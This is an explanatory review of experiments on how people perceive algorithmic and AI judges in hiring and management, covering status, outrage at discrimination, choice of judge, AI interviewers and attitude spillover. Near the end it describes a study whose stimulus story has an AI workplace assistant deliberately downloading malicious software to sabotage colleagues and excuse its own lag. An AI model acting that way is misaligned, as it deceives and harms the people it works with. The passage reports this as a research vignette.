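One possible reason is that being managed by software seems demeaning. *Algorithmic management diminishes status* (Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues, 2023) defines status as the respect or admiration a person receives from others. It argues that people think algorithms can manage only simple work, so an algorithmic boss suggests that the job is simple and almost anyone could do it.

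In the first study, 229 full-time US workers rated the status of their current job, then imagined that an AI had replaced their boss and rated it again. Average status fell from 5.14 to 4.67 on a seven-point scale. Part of the drop could have come from the idea of losing a familiar boss, so in a later study all 203 participants imagined that their boss was leaving. Their imagined job was rating social media posts, and the new boss would be either a person or an AI. Status averaged 4.21 under the person and 3.92 under the AI, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.053).

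People judged colleagues the same way they judged themselves. Among 802 participants who considered a remote data job, those who read about an algorithmic manager gave the job holder less status (3.69) than those who read about a human manager (4.09). The gap did not differ significantly between participants' own jobs and a colleague's, so it cannot come entirely from people's worries about how a machine would treat them.

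These managers were all imaginary, but for their last study Jago and colleagues built a working one from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released before ChatGPT. They hired 202 US adults to invent a name for a coffee shop in Los Angeles. GPT-3 commented on each person's first suggestion, then scored a second one out of 50. Participants expected the best fifth to earn a $1 bonus. Half the participants believed the manager was a person, and the program waited 20 seconds before every reply to make this plausible.

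Everyone had the same AI manager, and only the label differed. People who thought it was an algorithm felt that the company saw them as having lower status, both before they started (3.08, against 3.50) and after they had received their score (3.17, against 3.63). Experience with a competent AI manager did not measurably narrow this gap. This group also felt treated with less respect. Their trust in the manager was lower beforehand. Afterwards, the gap in trust was no longer significant, but the change in the gap was not significant either.

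If people lose status because of the kind of boss they have, the loss should be about the same whether they score well or badly. Jago and colleagues found no significant interaction between the label and the score. But this is a weak test, because most scores fell between about 32 and 43 out of 50, participants could not yet know whether they had won the bonus, and very few of them received anything like a rejection.

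### Why mediation analysis is weak evidence

Jago and colleagues used *mediation analysis* to test whether people infer low status because they think the work is simple. This method estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, called the mediator:

indirect effect = a × b

Here *a* is the effect of the AI label on the mediator, and *b* is the difference in the outcome that goes with one extra point of the mediator among people who saw the same label. In the social media study, participants expected others to see the job as 0.53 points less complex under the AI. The published indirect effect of −0.28 implies that each extra point of complexity went with about 0.53 points more status:

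−0.53 × 0.53 ≈ −0.28

The whole difference in status was −0.29, so complexity seems to explain nearly all of it.

As in Yam's robot experiment, the weakness is in *b*, here the effect of perceived complexity on status. Participants were randomly assigned to read about an AI, but their views of the job's complexity were not randomly assigned. A participant who found the imaginary job appealing may have rated it high on both complexity and status, even if neither affected the other. People may also have called the job complex because it seemed prestigious. Jago and colleagues acknowledge that they could have cause and effect reversed and that they measured no rival mediator. They also didn't ask about complexity in the GPT-3 study, so their explanation remains untested with a working AI manager.

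The same caution applies to other explanations in this field, including the idea that people react worse to being accepted by an algorithm because they find it harder to take credit for the acceptance. Researchers can test a mediator more convincingly by changing it directly. They can run one experiment that randomises the judge and measures the mediator, and another that randomises the mediator and measures the reaction. *Algorithms in personnel selection* (2023) sets out two randomised experiments intended to test mediation. The mediator is what applicants think an employer intends by using an algorithm. They might think the employer wants to find the best people or just to save money.

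### Whether the judge meant it

People may also ask why the judge decided as it did. They may suspect a recruiter who rejects women of sexism, but think a program that does so is only following its data. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues tested this idea in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, with experiments from around 2020. Participants read stories about discrimination against other people. Most of the stories drew on a recruiting program that Amazon abandoned after finding that it marked down women's résumés. The judge in the experiments was either a man or an invented program called CompNet.

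Participants were less outraged by the program in all four of the initial comparisons, which covered race, age and gender. The gap ranged from 0.80 standard deviations in a sample of 113 people to 0.26 in a broadly representative UK sample of about 1,275. Average outrage at the program was still high, between 5.4 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale.

In another experiment, participants also rated the judge's motives, such as whether the judge disliked Black people. They rated the program 1.09 points lower on prejudice and were 0.45 points less outraged. In a mediation analysis, the difference in perceived prejudice accounted for the whole gap in outrage. Participants may have given the program low prejudice scores simply because "dislikes" is an odd word to use about software. When participants in a later study rated whether the judge was fair or biased instead, the gap in ratings of the judge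 was 0.38 standard deviations, down from 1.03, but that study also used a different story.

Bigman and colleagues then did what a mediation analysis cannot do and varied the apparent motive at random. Of 783 participants, some read that CompNet came from a company founded by men that was hostile to women. Others read that it came from a company founded by women that paid both sexes equally. The average ratings were:

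| Who discriminated against women | Perceived prejudice | Outrage |
|---|---|---|
| A man | 5.10 | 5.85 |
| Program from the hostile company | 5.05 | 5.83 |
| Program, company not described | 4.20 | 5.52 |
| Program from the egalitarian company | 3.79 | 4.96 |

The program from the hostile company provoked as much outrage as the man did. This is better evidence that perceived motives matter, and it shows that people can attribute prejudice to software if they know something bad about its makers. However, participants' anger at the company itself may have affected their answers about its program.

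Less outrage did not clearly lead to milder demands. The researchers asked 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms to imagine the discrimination happening at their own company. They were less outraged when the program discriminated than when the man did, but did not differ significantly in whether they wanted the program or man replaced, or in whether they thought the company should apologise, run an audit and try to hire more women.

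None of these participants had been subject to the decision themselves, and people who identify with the victims may react differently. In the UK sample, where the victims were women, men's outrage was 0.44 points lower when a program discriminated than when a person did, while women's was only 0.16 points lower, which was not quite significant. The difference between the sexes was significant, but Bigman and colleagues had not planned this comparison. It suggests that a woman rejected by the program might excuse it less readily than an onlooker would.

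A rejection could even hurt more when the judge seems impartial, because an applicant who can't blame prejudice may blame herself. Bigman and colleagues found a hint of similar reasoning among onlookers. When a program rather than a man gave immigrants lower credit limits, participants agreed slightly more that nationalities differ in how they handle money (3.02 against 2.84 on a five-point scale, p = 0.054). They may have taken the program's decision as a sign that the stereotype was true. Rejected applicants who reasoned this way would blame themselves more after an algorithm's verdict, the opposite of what the Bielefeld study found. However, that study was about ordinary job applications, in which applicants may not have suspected prejudice.

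### Predictions for selected and rejected people

The explanations make different predictions about how people react to an AI compared with a human who gives the same verdict.

| Explanation | If selected | If rejected |
|---|---|---|
| People credit themselves for success and blame any judge for failure | Less credit to oneself and a lower rating of the judge | Little difference |
| An AI's verdict is weaker evidence about a person | Less pride | Less self-blame |
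| An AI boss implies simple work | Lower status | Lower status, by about the same amount |
| An AI has no motives | Less pleasure, because its approval expresses no goodwill | Less anger, but possibly more self-blame |

Yalcin and colleagues tested both predictions in the first row, and the ratings of companies in their study were consistent with them. The Bielefeld result on self-blame counts against the prediction for rejected people and supports the one below it. It is less certain whether people take less pride in being accepted by an AI than by a human, because the evidence comes mainly from customers' opinions of companies. Jago and colleagues compared people with higher and lower scores, but did not compare selected people with rejected ones.

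The predictions about motives are the least tested. Bigman and colleagues studied only onlookers' anger at harmful decisions. The prediction about goodwill extends their argument to good news. It could explain why people welcomed acceptance by an algorithm more when it came with a cartoon named Sam, because it is easier to imagine that Sam likes them. The attribution account explains that result equally well, since praise from Sam may also be easier to take personally.

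More than one explanation can be true of the same person. An employee whom an AI promotes may be pleased with the raise, take less pride in the promotion than if her manager had chosen her, and worry that colleagues will think her new job is routine. A single rating of fairness or trust combines all of these reactions. Similarly, an employer that asks rejected applicants only what they think of the company could find no difference between human and AI rejections, even if applicants rejected by a human blame themselves more.

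## Choosing between a human and an algorithmic judge

People risk nothing by calling an algorithm unfair on a questionnaire, so some researchers have asked them to choose who judges them, or whether to be judged at all, with money or a real job at stake. Even then, researchers may not be able to tell whether someone avoids an algorithm because she dislikes it or because she expects to lose.

### What a choice of judge reveals

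Suppose a worker is competing with one other person for a job and can choose the judge. If she cares only about her prospects and her feelings about the judge, the advantage of the algorithm to her, in money, is

(chance of selection by the algorithm − chance of selection by the human) × value of the job + liking for the algorithm

Liking is the amount she would pay to have the algorithm judge her instead of a human if her chances were the same with both. It is negative if she would pay to avoid the algorithm. She should choose the algorithm if the total is above zero.

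Her chances depend on how accurate each judge is and on how good she thinks she is. In this invented example, the job is worth £10, the algorithm picks the better candidate 70% of the time, and a human manager does so 60% of the time. A worker who is 65% sure that she is the better candidate should put her chance of selection by the algorithm at

0.65 × 0.7 + 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.56

The first term is the chance that she is better and the algorithm judges correctly, and the second is the chance that she is worse and it makes a mistake. The same calculation for the manager gives 0.53, so the algorithm is worth 30p more to her. A worker who is only 35% sure she is better has a 0.44 chance of being picked by the algorithm and a 0.47 chance of being picked by the manager, so the manager is worth 30p more to her. She should choose the manager even if she has nothing against algorithms, because a less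 accurate judge is more likely to pick her by mistake.

The confident worker would also choose the manager if she were willing to give up more than 30p to avoid the algorithm. She would then be acting out of aversion, and the other worker out of self-interest. To tell these motives apart, researchers have to measure what people believe about their chances, or change those beliefs.

### Letting workers pick a manager or an algorithm

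Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2022), in *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms*, had 744 Americans play workers and 754 play managers. Workers spent two minutes on visual reasoning puzzles, two minutes counting the zeros in grids of digits, and two minutes on a "job task" that mixed both. A manager or an algorithm then hired one worker from each pair, with the aim of picking the one who had done better at the job task. Both had the workers' gender and their scores on the first two tasks, but not their job-task scores. Hired workers earned an extra 50p.

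The managers were real participants, and the algorithm was a working formula that the researchers had fitted to other workers' results:

predicted job score = 0.33 × puzzle score + 0.39 × counting score − 0.35 (if male) + 2.6

The formula deducts points from men because women did better at the job task than men with the same scores on the first two tasks. Each manager studied the full results of 20 workers before choosing one worker from each of 20 pairs. The algorithm picked the better worker in 67% of pairs and the managers in 56%.

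When workers knew only in general terms how the algorithm worked, 47% chose it over a manager. Dargnies and her co-authors call the other 53% algorithm-averse, but acknowledge that avoiding the algorithm was rational for some of them. About 255 workers faced this choice, too few for such a narrow split to show that workers in general preferred managers.

Self-interest explains part of the pattern. A worker who thought she had beaten 60% of the others was about 3 percentage points more likely to choose the algorithm than one who thought she had beaten 50%, as the model predicts if workers believe the algorithm is more accurate. Workers' actual scores did not predict their choice. Workers also tended to pick the judge they expected to favour their own gender. If they thought the algorithm would hire ten more men per hundred than managers would, women were about 8 percentage points less likely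 to choose it and men were about 4 points more likely.

Workers gained little from pursuing their own interest, because their beliefs about the judges were often wrong. Only 50.5% chose the judge that was more likely to hire them, about what would be expected by chance. On average, they expected both judges to hire more men than women, but both favoured women over men with similar scores.

A second group of workers learned that the algorithm ignored gender, although managers still saw it. In this group 59% chose the algorithm, 12 points more than in the first group. Men and women responded similarly, even though removing gender took away an advantage women didn't know they had. Dargnies and colleagues conclude that people dislike being judged by gender, whoever benefits. Workers who thought the algorithm favoured the other gender did not react more strongly to the change, so self-interest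 is a less likely explanation. But the change may also have drawn attention to the managers, who could still discriminate.

A third group saw the whole formula, including the deduction for men. In this group, 51% chose the algorithm, not significantly more than in the first group. Surprisingly, the formula did not put men off more than women.

### Showing managers their own mistakes

Managers could also hand their hiring decisions to the algorithm. They earned £2 for each correct decision, and most would have earned more by delegating, but only 34% did. In another group, managers first learned how many of their 20 choices had been right, and 50% delegated. No worker had been told whether they were hired, so the result does not show how being hired or rejected affects which judge a worker chooses.

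Dargnies and her co-authors attribute the increase to managers' overconfidence, but the average manager was barely overconfident, guessing 11.5 correct choices when the true number was 11.2. They estimate that feedback made managers about 13 percentage points more likely to delegate even when they had guessed their score correctly, and about 3 points more likely still for each choice by which they had overestimated it. Correcting overconfidence therefore explains only a small part of the average effect. Perhaps managers found a score of 11 out of 20 harder to ignore once someone had confirmed it.

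In Dietvorst's experiments, people lost confidence in a model after seeing its errors. These managers saw only their own errors, which may be why feedback had the opposite effect.

### Deciding whether to apply

Dargnies's workers had to accept one judge or the other, but job seekers can also decide not to apply. *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) studied that decision with 1,191 people in the UK. Participants did addition problems, then wrote a short application about their motivation, their strategy and how well they thought they had done. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and human participants playing employers scored the applications from 1 to 10.

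Before seeing any scores, participants decided whether to enter a contest against three others. The highest-scoring application won £16 and the others won nothing, while anyone who stayed out received £4. Since 0.25 × £16 = £4, entering pays on average only for someone with more than a 25% chance of winning. The researchers ranked all four applications regardless of who had entered, so participants did not need to guess what their rivals would do. Each person made the decision four times, once for each way of scoring:

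| Who gave the final score | Men who applied | Women who applied |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| Human, after seeing GPT-4o's score | 32.4% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o, after seeing the human's score | 30.9% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o | 30.0% | 28.8% |

When GPT-4o alone evaluated applicants, 46 fewer people applied than when a human alone did, a drop of 3.9 percentage points. The drop was statistically significant for both men and women. When a human made the final decision after seeing GPT-4o's score, the drop was smaller and not statistically significant.

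Irlenbusch and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o deterred women more than men, but the evidence is weak. Applications fell by 4.6 points among women and 3.2 among men, and a rough calculation from the published p-values gives that difference a standard error of about 2.4 points. The researchers also conclude that GPT-4o mainly deterred people who dislike competition. They had measured competitiveness earlier by offering a choice between a fixed payment for each correct sum and a tournament that paid only the best of four. With GPT-4o alone, applications fell by 4.3 points among people who had avoided the tournament and 2.9 among those who had entered it. The evidence that competitiveness made a difference is also weak and comes mainly from men.

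People may have stayed out of the tournament because they expected to do badly. On average, they thought GPT-4o would score them about 0.7 points lower than a human would. If GPT-4o marked everyone lower, the ranking would not change, but participants may not have thought of this. Women who avoided the tournament expected an average score of 5.86 from GPT-4o but received 6.24.

The drop in applications stayed the same when Irlenbusch and his co-authors adjusted for expected scores, but this doesn't rule out low expectations as the cause. Their model treats a person's expected scores from all four ways of scoring as fixed characteristics of that person, which cannot explain why the person's four decisions differ. A better test would match each decision with the score, or preferably the rank, that the person expected from that judge.

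The effect may be larger in real job markets. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* reports a field experiment by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab with 4,562 jobseekers. Those told that AI would match them with employers were about a quarter less likely to take part than those told that humans would. The comparable fall in Irlenbusch's experiment was about 12%. Jobseekers told nothing about the method were also more likely to take part than those told about AI, which fits Yalcin's finding that people assume a human decides unless told otherwise. The Stanford experiment examined how AI changes the competition that jobseekers expect. If they stay away because they expect more rivals, they are responding to their chances of being hired and may not dislike AI.

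### Choosing an AI interviewer for a real job

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) found that 78% of job applicants who chose between a human and an AI interviewer picked the AI. From March to June 2025, the researchers worked with a company that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines. They randomly assigned 67,056 applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two.

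The applicants, however, were choosing only an interviewer. They knew that a human recruiter would review every interview and make every hiring decision. The experiment therefore shows that many people will talk to an AI to get a job, but it does not test whether they would let one decide whether they get it.

Convenience probably explains much of the preference for the AI. Applicants could speak to it whenever they liked, even right after the invitation arrived, whereas a human recruiter had to find time for them. Among people who applied remotely, 82% chose the AI, compared with 69% of those who had come to a recruitment centre in person. The procedure may also have favoured the AI, because the AI phoned anyone who had not chosen in time, explained how it worked and asked for their decision.

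Liking for AI seems to have mattered less. In a survey that 14% of invited applicants completed, 77% of those who expected AI to affect them positively at work had chosen the AI interviewer, as had 65% of those who expected it to affect them negatively. Applicants whom researchers had assigned to an AI interviewer rated their interviews about as fair as those assigned to a human did, so fairness ratings would not have predicted the AI's popularity.

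Choosing the AI may have been in applicants' interest, though they had little way of knowing it. Of the applications assigned to the AI, 9.7% led to a job offer, compared with 8.7% of those assigned to a human. The company's recruiters had mostly expected no difference or a worse result with the AI.

Applicants who chose the AI did slightly worse on the company's tests than those who chose a human. They averaged 3.14 against 3.37 out of 6 for language and 47.5 against 49.8 out of 100 for analytical skills. In Dargnies's experiment, confident workers were more likely to choose the algorithm. These results do not necessarily conflict, because confident workers are not necessarily more able and the AI interviewer did not decide whom to hire. Applicants also took the tests after the interview, so it could have affected who stayed to take them.

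If weaker applicants are more likely than stronger ones to choose the AI, employers can treat the choice as evidence of an applicant's ability. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all applicants are strong, and that 70% of strong and 85% of weak applicants choose the AI. Then 67% of those who choose a human are strong, compared with 45% of those who choose the AI. An employer who knew this would have reason to favour people who asked for a human.

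Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model of this problem by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi, based on data from the same recruitment company. If the employer ignores applicants' choice of interviewer, more people get jobs, including some who are poorly suited to them. If it takes the choice into account, strong applicants gain and weaker ones do worse than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random, even when everyone understands what the choice reveals. Applicants then have to consider both which interviewer suits them and what the employer will infer from their choice. In the field experiment, recruiters could see whether applicants had chosen their interviewer when dealing with them in person, but not when handling remote applications.

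### Who is more willing to face an algorithm

Some people have reason to expect unfair treatment from a human. *Click to begin your digital interview* (Koch-Bayram, Kaibel and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people who had experienced discrimination at work objected less to algorithms. In two experiments, 209 Americans and 302 Britons recorded answers to three interview questions, supposedly to help a company improve its hiring. The researchers told them that either an algorithm or a person would evaluate the recordings. In fact neither did, and the recordings never left participants' computers.

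Before receiving any verdict, participants rated the fairness of the process on a five-point scale. They rated it lower with an algorithm than with a person, by 0.31 points in the first experiment and 0.53 in the second. The gap was wider among people who reported little experience of discrimination, at 0.65 and 0.78 points. Among those who reported a lot, it disappeared in the first experiment and shrank to 0.24 points in the second, which was not statistically significant. So people with more experience of discrimination objected less to the algorithm, but they did not clearly prefer it.

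Most of the change came from lower ratings of the human. In the first experiment, participants who scored one point higher on the discrimination scale rated the human 0.22 points lower on fairness on average, but the algorithm only 0.09 points higher. The second experiment showed the same pattern, which suggests that discrimination reduces people's faith in human judges more than it increases their faith in algorithms. Participants' gender and ethnicity did not significantly change the gap between human and algorithm, so their own experiences of discrimination seem to have mattered more than belonging to a group that often faces it. But the researchers could not randomise those experiences, and people who report more discrimination may differ in other ways.

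*Justice Evaluations of Algorithmic Management* also found that people who had experienced discrimination by humans objected less to algorithmic management. In another of its studies, earlier discrimination by an algorithm had no detectable effect on how people judged algorithmic management.

People may also favour an algorithm when they doubt that the human will be impartial. Irlenbusch and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Pethig and Kroenung in which women preferred algorithms more strongly when the alternative was a man. They also cite field experiments by Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci on recruitment in technology, in which the prospect of being assessed by AI more than doubled the share of women among the top applicants. The main reason was that women believed AI to be more objective.

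In Irlenbusch's own experiment, evaluation by GPT-4o discouraged women from applying. Women may have had more reason to fear bias at technology companies than in an online addition contest. Hiding participants' gender from the evaluators did not significantly change how many people applied. This need not conflict with Dargnies's result. In Dargnies's experiment only the algorithm ignored gender, whereas Irlenbusch's team hid it from both the human and AI evaluators, which gave participants no new reason to prefer either.

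A general promise of impartiality seems to have little effect. In their second experiment, Koch-Bayram and colleagues told half the participants that the company had chosen its algorithm, or its manager, to prevent prejudice and make decisions objective. These participants were somewhat more likely to believe that this was the company's reason, but they did not rate the process as significantly fairer, and people who had experienced discrimination responded no differently. Dargnies's workers were told something more specific, that the algorithm did not use gender. A fact about the algorithm's inputs may be more convincing than a company's praise for its own methods.

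### Choosing again after a verdict

None of these experiments tested whether people change judges after learning the result. Dargnies's workers chose once, before the managers had made their decisions. Irlenbusch's participants made all four decisions without feedback, and Jabarian and Henkel's applicants chose before their interviews. About 8% of those applicants applied more than once, so the data may include some who were rejected and later had a choice of interviewer. However, people who reapply are probably not typical.

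The closest evidence comes from the lottery experiments in which participants became more likely to abandon an algorithm after a payoff of zero. Unlike a lottery payoff, though, a rejection may show something about a person's ability.

To study this properly, researchers could let people choose a judge but follow that choice only half the time, assigning a judge at random otherwise. The random half would provide comparable groups judged by a human and by an algorithm. After receiving a verdict, everyone would choose a judge for a new contest. Researchers could measure how much more often people choose the algorithm after it selects them than after it rejects them, and do the same for people judged by a human.

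Even a clear difference between selected and rejected people would not prove resentment. Consider again the invented worker who is 65% sure that she is better than her rival, with an algorithm that is right 70% of the time and a manager who is right 60% of the time. If the algorithm rejects her, Bayes' rule lowers her confidence to 44%:

(0.65 × 0.3) ÷ (0.65 × 0.3 + 0.35 × 0.7) ≈ 0.44

After the algorithm rejects her, she thinks she is probably the weaker candidate, so for a rematch on new tasks she should choose the manager, who is the less accurate judge. If the manager had rejected her instead, her confidence that she was the stronger candidate would have fallen only to 55%, and she would do better to choose the algorithm. In both cases she should avoid the judge that rejected her, even though she resents neither.

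Researchers would therefore need to ask people how they rate their chances with each judge, before and after the verdict. If people whom the algorithm rejected then avoided it more than the change in their expected chances could explain, that would be evidence that rejection had made them like it less.

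## Whether one verdict changes attitudes to AI in general

A worker rejected by an algorithm may try to avoid it next time. She may also grow warier of other algorithms, or decide that governments should not let AI grant parole or allocate food stamps. Yotam Margalit of King's College London and Shir Raviv of Tel Aviv University tested whether a verdict at work changes these wider attitudes, and found no sign that it does. Other researchers gave participants a different kind of bad news, that an algorithm had made mistakes, and found that people readily generalised from it to other algorithms.

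### The same work at two rates of pay

Margalit and Raviv ran the three-wave worker experiment mentioned earlier, starting on Amazon Mechanical Turk in February 2023. In the first wave, American workers completed a survey for $0.80. They said whether they would support using a predictive algorithm instead of a human for decisions such as where police patrol, who receives parole or a visa, and where to put street lights. They also answered questions about an inkblot, which made it more believable that someone could later judge how they think.

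The workers then read descriptions of two eight-minute tasks. One paid $1 for cataloguing short texts, and the other paid $3 for rating comments. The higher-paying task was recommended for competent people who were good at seeing the bigger picture.

Three days later, workers who followed a link learned which task they had been given. The message attributed the decision to an algorithm or to a named member of staff, such as Danielle or Daniel. Workers given the $1 task read that the decision-maker had evaluated their earlier answers and found them less suitable for the better task. In fact, the researchers had assigned both the decision-maker and the verdict at random. The work was the same in both tasks, and everyone rated the tone of eight comments by experts, which were about AI for some workers and about fashion for others.

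Four to seven days after the task, 1,502 workers again answered questions about AI in public policy, this time in what looked like an unrelated survey from a different employer.

Many workers took the verdict personally. When the researchers invited comments on the decision, 36% responded, and about three-quarters of those had received the worse task. One wrote, "An algorithm doesn't know me personally". Another complained that "Danielle has no idea who I am". The objections are almost the same, so people can feel that a human judge, as well as an algorithm, has overlooked what is special about them.

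### No measurable change in views on policy

Margalit and Raviv described two possible effects in their preregistration for this part of the experiment, *The Evolving Politics of using AI-based Algorithms in Public Policy* (2023). Working under an algorithm might make people more comfortable with AI regardless of the verdict, or their support for AI might rise after a good verdict and fall after a bad one.

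Margalit and Raviv found that having an algorithmic boss had no significant effect on workers' answers to eight policy questions, which were combined into a single score. The estimated change in this score was between 0.001 and 0.010 points, depending on the statistical model. The planned analysis covered only workers who had read about fashion, because reading about AI could itself change their views. The result was the same in the full sample, and when the researchers asked some of the questions straight after the task.

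The largest estimate, 0.010, has a t-statistic of 1.35, which implies a standard error of about 0.007 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.005 to 0.025. These numbers look tiny partly because the scale is narrow. After adjustment for earlier answers, workers' scores typically varied by only about 0.1 points or slightly more. Even so, the interval makes a large effect of simply having an algorithmic boss unlikely.

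Workers whom the algorithm had turned down for the better task did not become significantly more opposed to AI in government either. This null result is less informative, because interactions are harder to detect. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of around 0.04 points, so it could easily have missed one half that size.

Most workers correctly identified who had assigned their task, so inattention does not explain the results. At the end of the final survey, 73% of workers in the algorithm group correctly said that the employer's algorithm had assigned it. In the human group, 79% correctly named a team member, and 10% mistakenly named the algorithm.

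Margalit and Raviv also used an instrumental-variable model to estimate the effect on workers who noticed the treatment. These estimates were larger than the intention-to-treat estimates, as expected, but still not significant.

### Reading about AI changed people's minds

The same workers did change their views after reading about AI. Those who rated mostly positive comments about AI moved 0.043 to 0.045 points towards supporting its use in public policy, compared with those who read about fashion. They were also 12 percentage points more likely to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction. Workers who read mostly negative comments were 8 percentage points less likely to support it.

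Positive comments raised support for AI even among people who were sceptical at first. Cheerful predictions about fashion did not, so a better mood does not explain the change. Views on using AI for parole and restraining orders, where opposition was strongest at the start, barely changed.

King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026), a news release about the experiment, describes the comments as "new, objective information", but they were experts' predictions from a 2018 survey, and seven of the eight that each worker read leaned the same way. Workers also had to rate every comment and explain which one they found most persuasive, which probably helped them absorb the arguments. According to the release, the final survey took place "weeks later", but it came within a week or so of the task, and nobody knows how long the change lasted.

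The contrast does not prove that information generally changes attitudes more than experience does. The comments were about AI's effects on society, which is close to the survey's topic, whereas the verdict was about who would earn an extra $2. But the response to the comments does show that workers' views could change and that the survey could detect it.

### Less satisfaction and less effort

When an algorithm made their assignment, workers were less satisfied with it (p < 0.001) and put less effort into the task (p < 0.05). They were also less likely to classify the comments correctly, but this difference was significant only at the 10% level, which is weak evidence when researchers examine several measures of performance.

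The plan in *The Effect of Algorithmic Management on Work Performance* measured accuracy by counting up to three errors, two of them on neutral comments, while the published measure covers only the comment whose tone was opposite to the others. The plan's satisfaction question also named the algorithm, which may have reminded workers of what they disliked.

The researchers expected some of these effects to depend on the verdict. They predicted that bad news would reduce satisfaction more when it came from a human, and that workers would feel less committed to an algorithmic employer, especially after an unfavourable decision. But in discussing the results, they compare the algorithm with the human without claiming that the gap differed between workers who received good news and those who received bad news. Their regressions include an interaction between decision-maker and verdict, so the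 coefficient on the algorithm may describe only one of those two groups. The lower satisfaction and effort are therefore evidence that the decision-maker mattered, but not that people reacted especially badly to rejection by an algorithm.

### How far an opinion should travel

People can reasonably think worse of one manager without changing their minds about AI policy. Players who missed the award in Cui and Yasseri's experiment rated their manager lower, but a manager's decision about a puzzle is weak evidence of whether software can place street lights well.

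A simple model shows what determines how far an opinion should spread. Suppose a person is unsure both about what algorithms in general are like and about how any one algorithm differs from the rest. When she learns something about one of them, her opinion of another should change by

change in opinion of the first × carry-over

where

carry-over = shared uncertainty ÷ (shared uncertainty + uncertainty about individual differences)

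with both kinds of uncertainty measured as variances. If she believes all algorithms are alike, the carry-over is 1, and one bad experience counts equally against every system. If she thinks they have little in common, it is close to 0. Suppose a rejection lowers her opinion of an algorithm by 1 point, and that she sees a carry-over of 0.6 to other hiring software but only 0.1 to software that advises on parole. Her opinion of the parole software should then fall by 0.1 points, which an experiment would struggle to detect.

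Margalit and Raviv offer a similar explanation, that people may apply what they learn only to similar tasks. None of their eight policy questions was about hiring or assigning work, where any effect on attitudes should have been strongest. They suggest asking people about AI in government after an algorithm has granted or denied them a visa, permit or benefit.

They also give two other explanations. People may not connect a personal experience with a political question unless journalists or politicians draw the connection for them. Or they may see the connection but think policy should depend on how AI affects society, not on how it affected them. The experiment cannot distinguish between the explanations because all predict no change.

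### Generalising from an algorithm's failure

People generalise much more readily from one algorithm to another when they know that the first made a mistake and the second does the same job. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants in total. In one, 205 people read a news story, based on a real case, about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly hours of home care had been cut from 56 to 32. Half read that an algorithm was responsible and half that a person was. They then estimated how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations.

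On a seven-point scale, the average was 5.32 for the second algorithm and 4.84 for the second person. The researchers call this greater readiness to generalise from an algorithm *algorithmic transference*. They found similar gaps, of about a third of a standard deviation, in a representative US sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology.

Longoni and colleagues argue that people see algorithms as more alike than humans are. In another study, 502 participants rated how similar algorithms doing this kind of work are to each other at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 4.46 for people. Knowing more about AI did not make participants less likely to transfer their judgment of one algorithm to others.

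Because everyone had read about a failure, these comparisons don't rule out that participants would have expected more mistakes from an algorithm than from a person even without the story. Longoni and colleagues tested their explanation by telling some participants that different contractors had trained the states' algorithms, which therefore had little in common. This lowered the second algorithm's expected likelihood of failure from 5.28 to 4.64, which was not significantly different from the likelihood for a person. A general dislike of algorithms should have persisted despite this information. The gap also disappeared when participants read that a person would make the final decision in the second state.

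Transference could also affect what people do. One study asked 201 people who were expecting a child or had one under 18 how willing they would be to apply for family benefits. Some read about an algorithm's errors and were asked about benefits that an algorithm in their own state would calculate, while others read about a human's errors and were asked about benefits that a human would calculate. The algorithm group was about 1 point less willing to apply on a seven-point scale. But the question was hypothetical, and perhaps few people who needed the money would really give it up.

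Margalit and Raviv's results are compatible with Longoni's. Longoni's participants received error feedback, because the story they read said that the calculations were wrong. Margalit and Raviv's workers received only outcome feedback. Some suspected a mistake, but nobody confirmed it. Longoni's participants also considered a second system that did the same job, and answered straight after reading about the first.

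### From one AI to all of them

Serious wrongdoing by one AI can affect how people judge other AIs, at least in a story. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) asked participants to read about a workplace assistant that was either an AI or a human. In one version, the assistant disrupted its colleagues' work by deliberately downloading malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software and did its job. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and others like it were to act immorally.

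The carry-over in the table is the rise in the group's rating divided by the rise in the assistant's own rating.

| Who misbehaved | Group | Rise for the assistant | Rise for the group | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistant | Chatbot assistants | 1.90 | 1.19 | 63% |
| Human assistant | Human assistants | 2.63 | 0.82 | 31% |
| AI named Ezal | AIs in general | 2.79 | 1.10 | 39% |
| Human named Ezal | Humans in general | 2.88 | 0.10 | 3% |

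The first two rows come from an experiment with 720 people, in which the rise for the group did not differ significantly between chatbots and humans. The last two come from an experiment with 684 people, in which the difference was significant. As the model predicts, opinions spread less from an assistant to a broad group than to a narrow one. But they still spread a good deal to AIs in general, and hardly at all to humans in general, perhaps because people already know how varied humans are.

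Manoli and colleagues conclude that people judge AIs as a group more harshly than humans for the actions of one member. Ratings of AIs in general did worsen more after one AI's sabotage than ratings of humans did after one human's. But participants who read about the AI still rated AIs as less likely to act immorally (3.61) than participants who read about the human rated humans (4.15).

A rejection is also much milder than sabotage. If verdicts do change attitudes to AI in general, these experiments suggest that they will do so mainly when people see them as proof of error or wrongdoing, for example after news that a hiring system has discriminated.

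### Whether the result would hold now

Only 15% of Margalit and Raviv's participants were familiar with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released less than three months before the experiment began. According to a later University of South Carolina survey, nearly half of US adults use AI tools for work, study or communication. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites surveys in which about a quarter of US adults and more than half of UK adults use AI every day.

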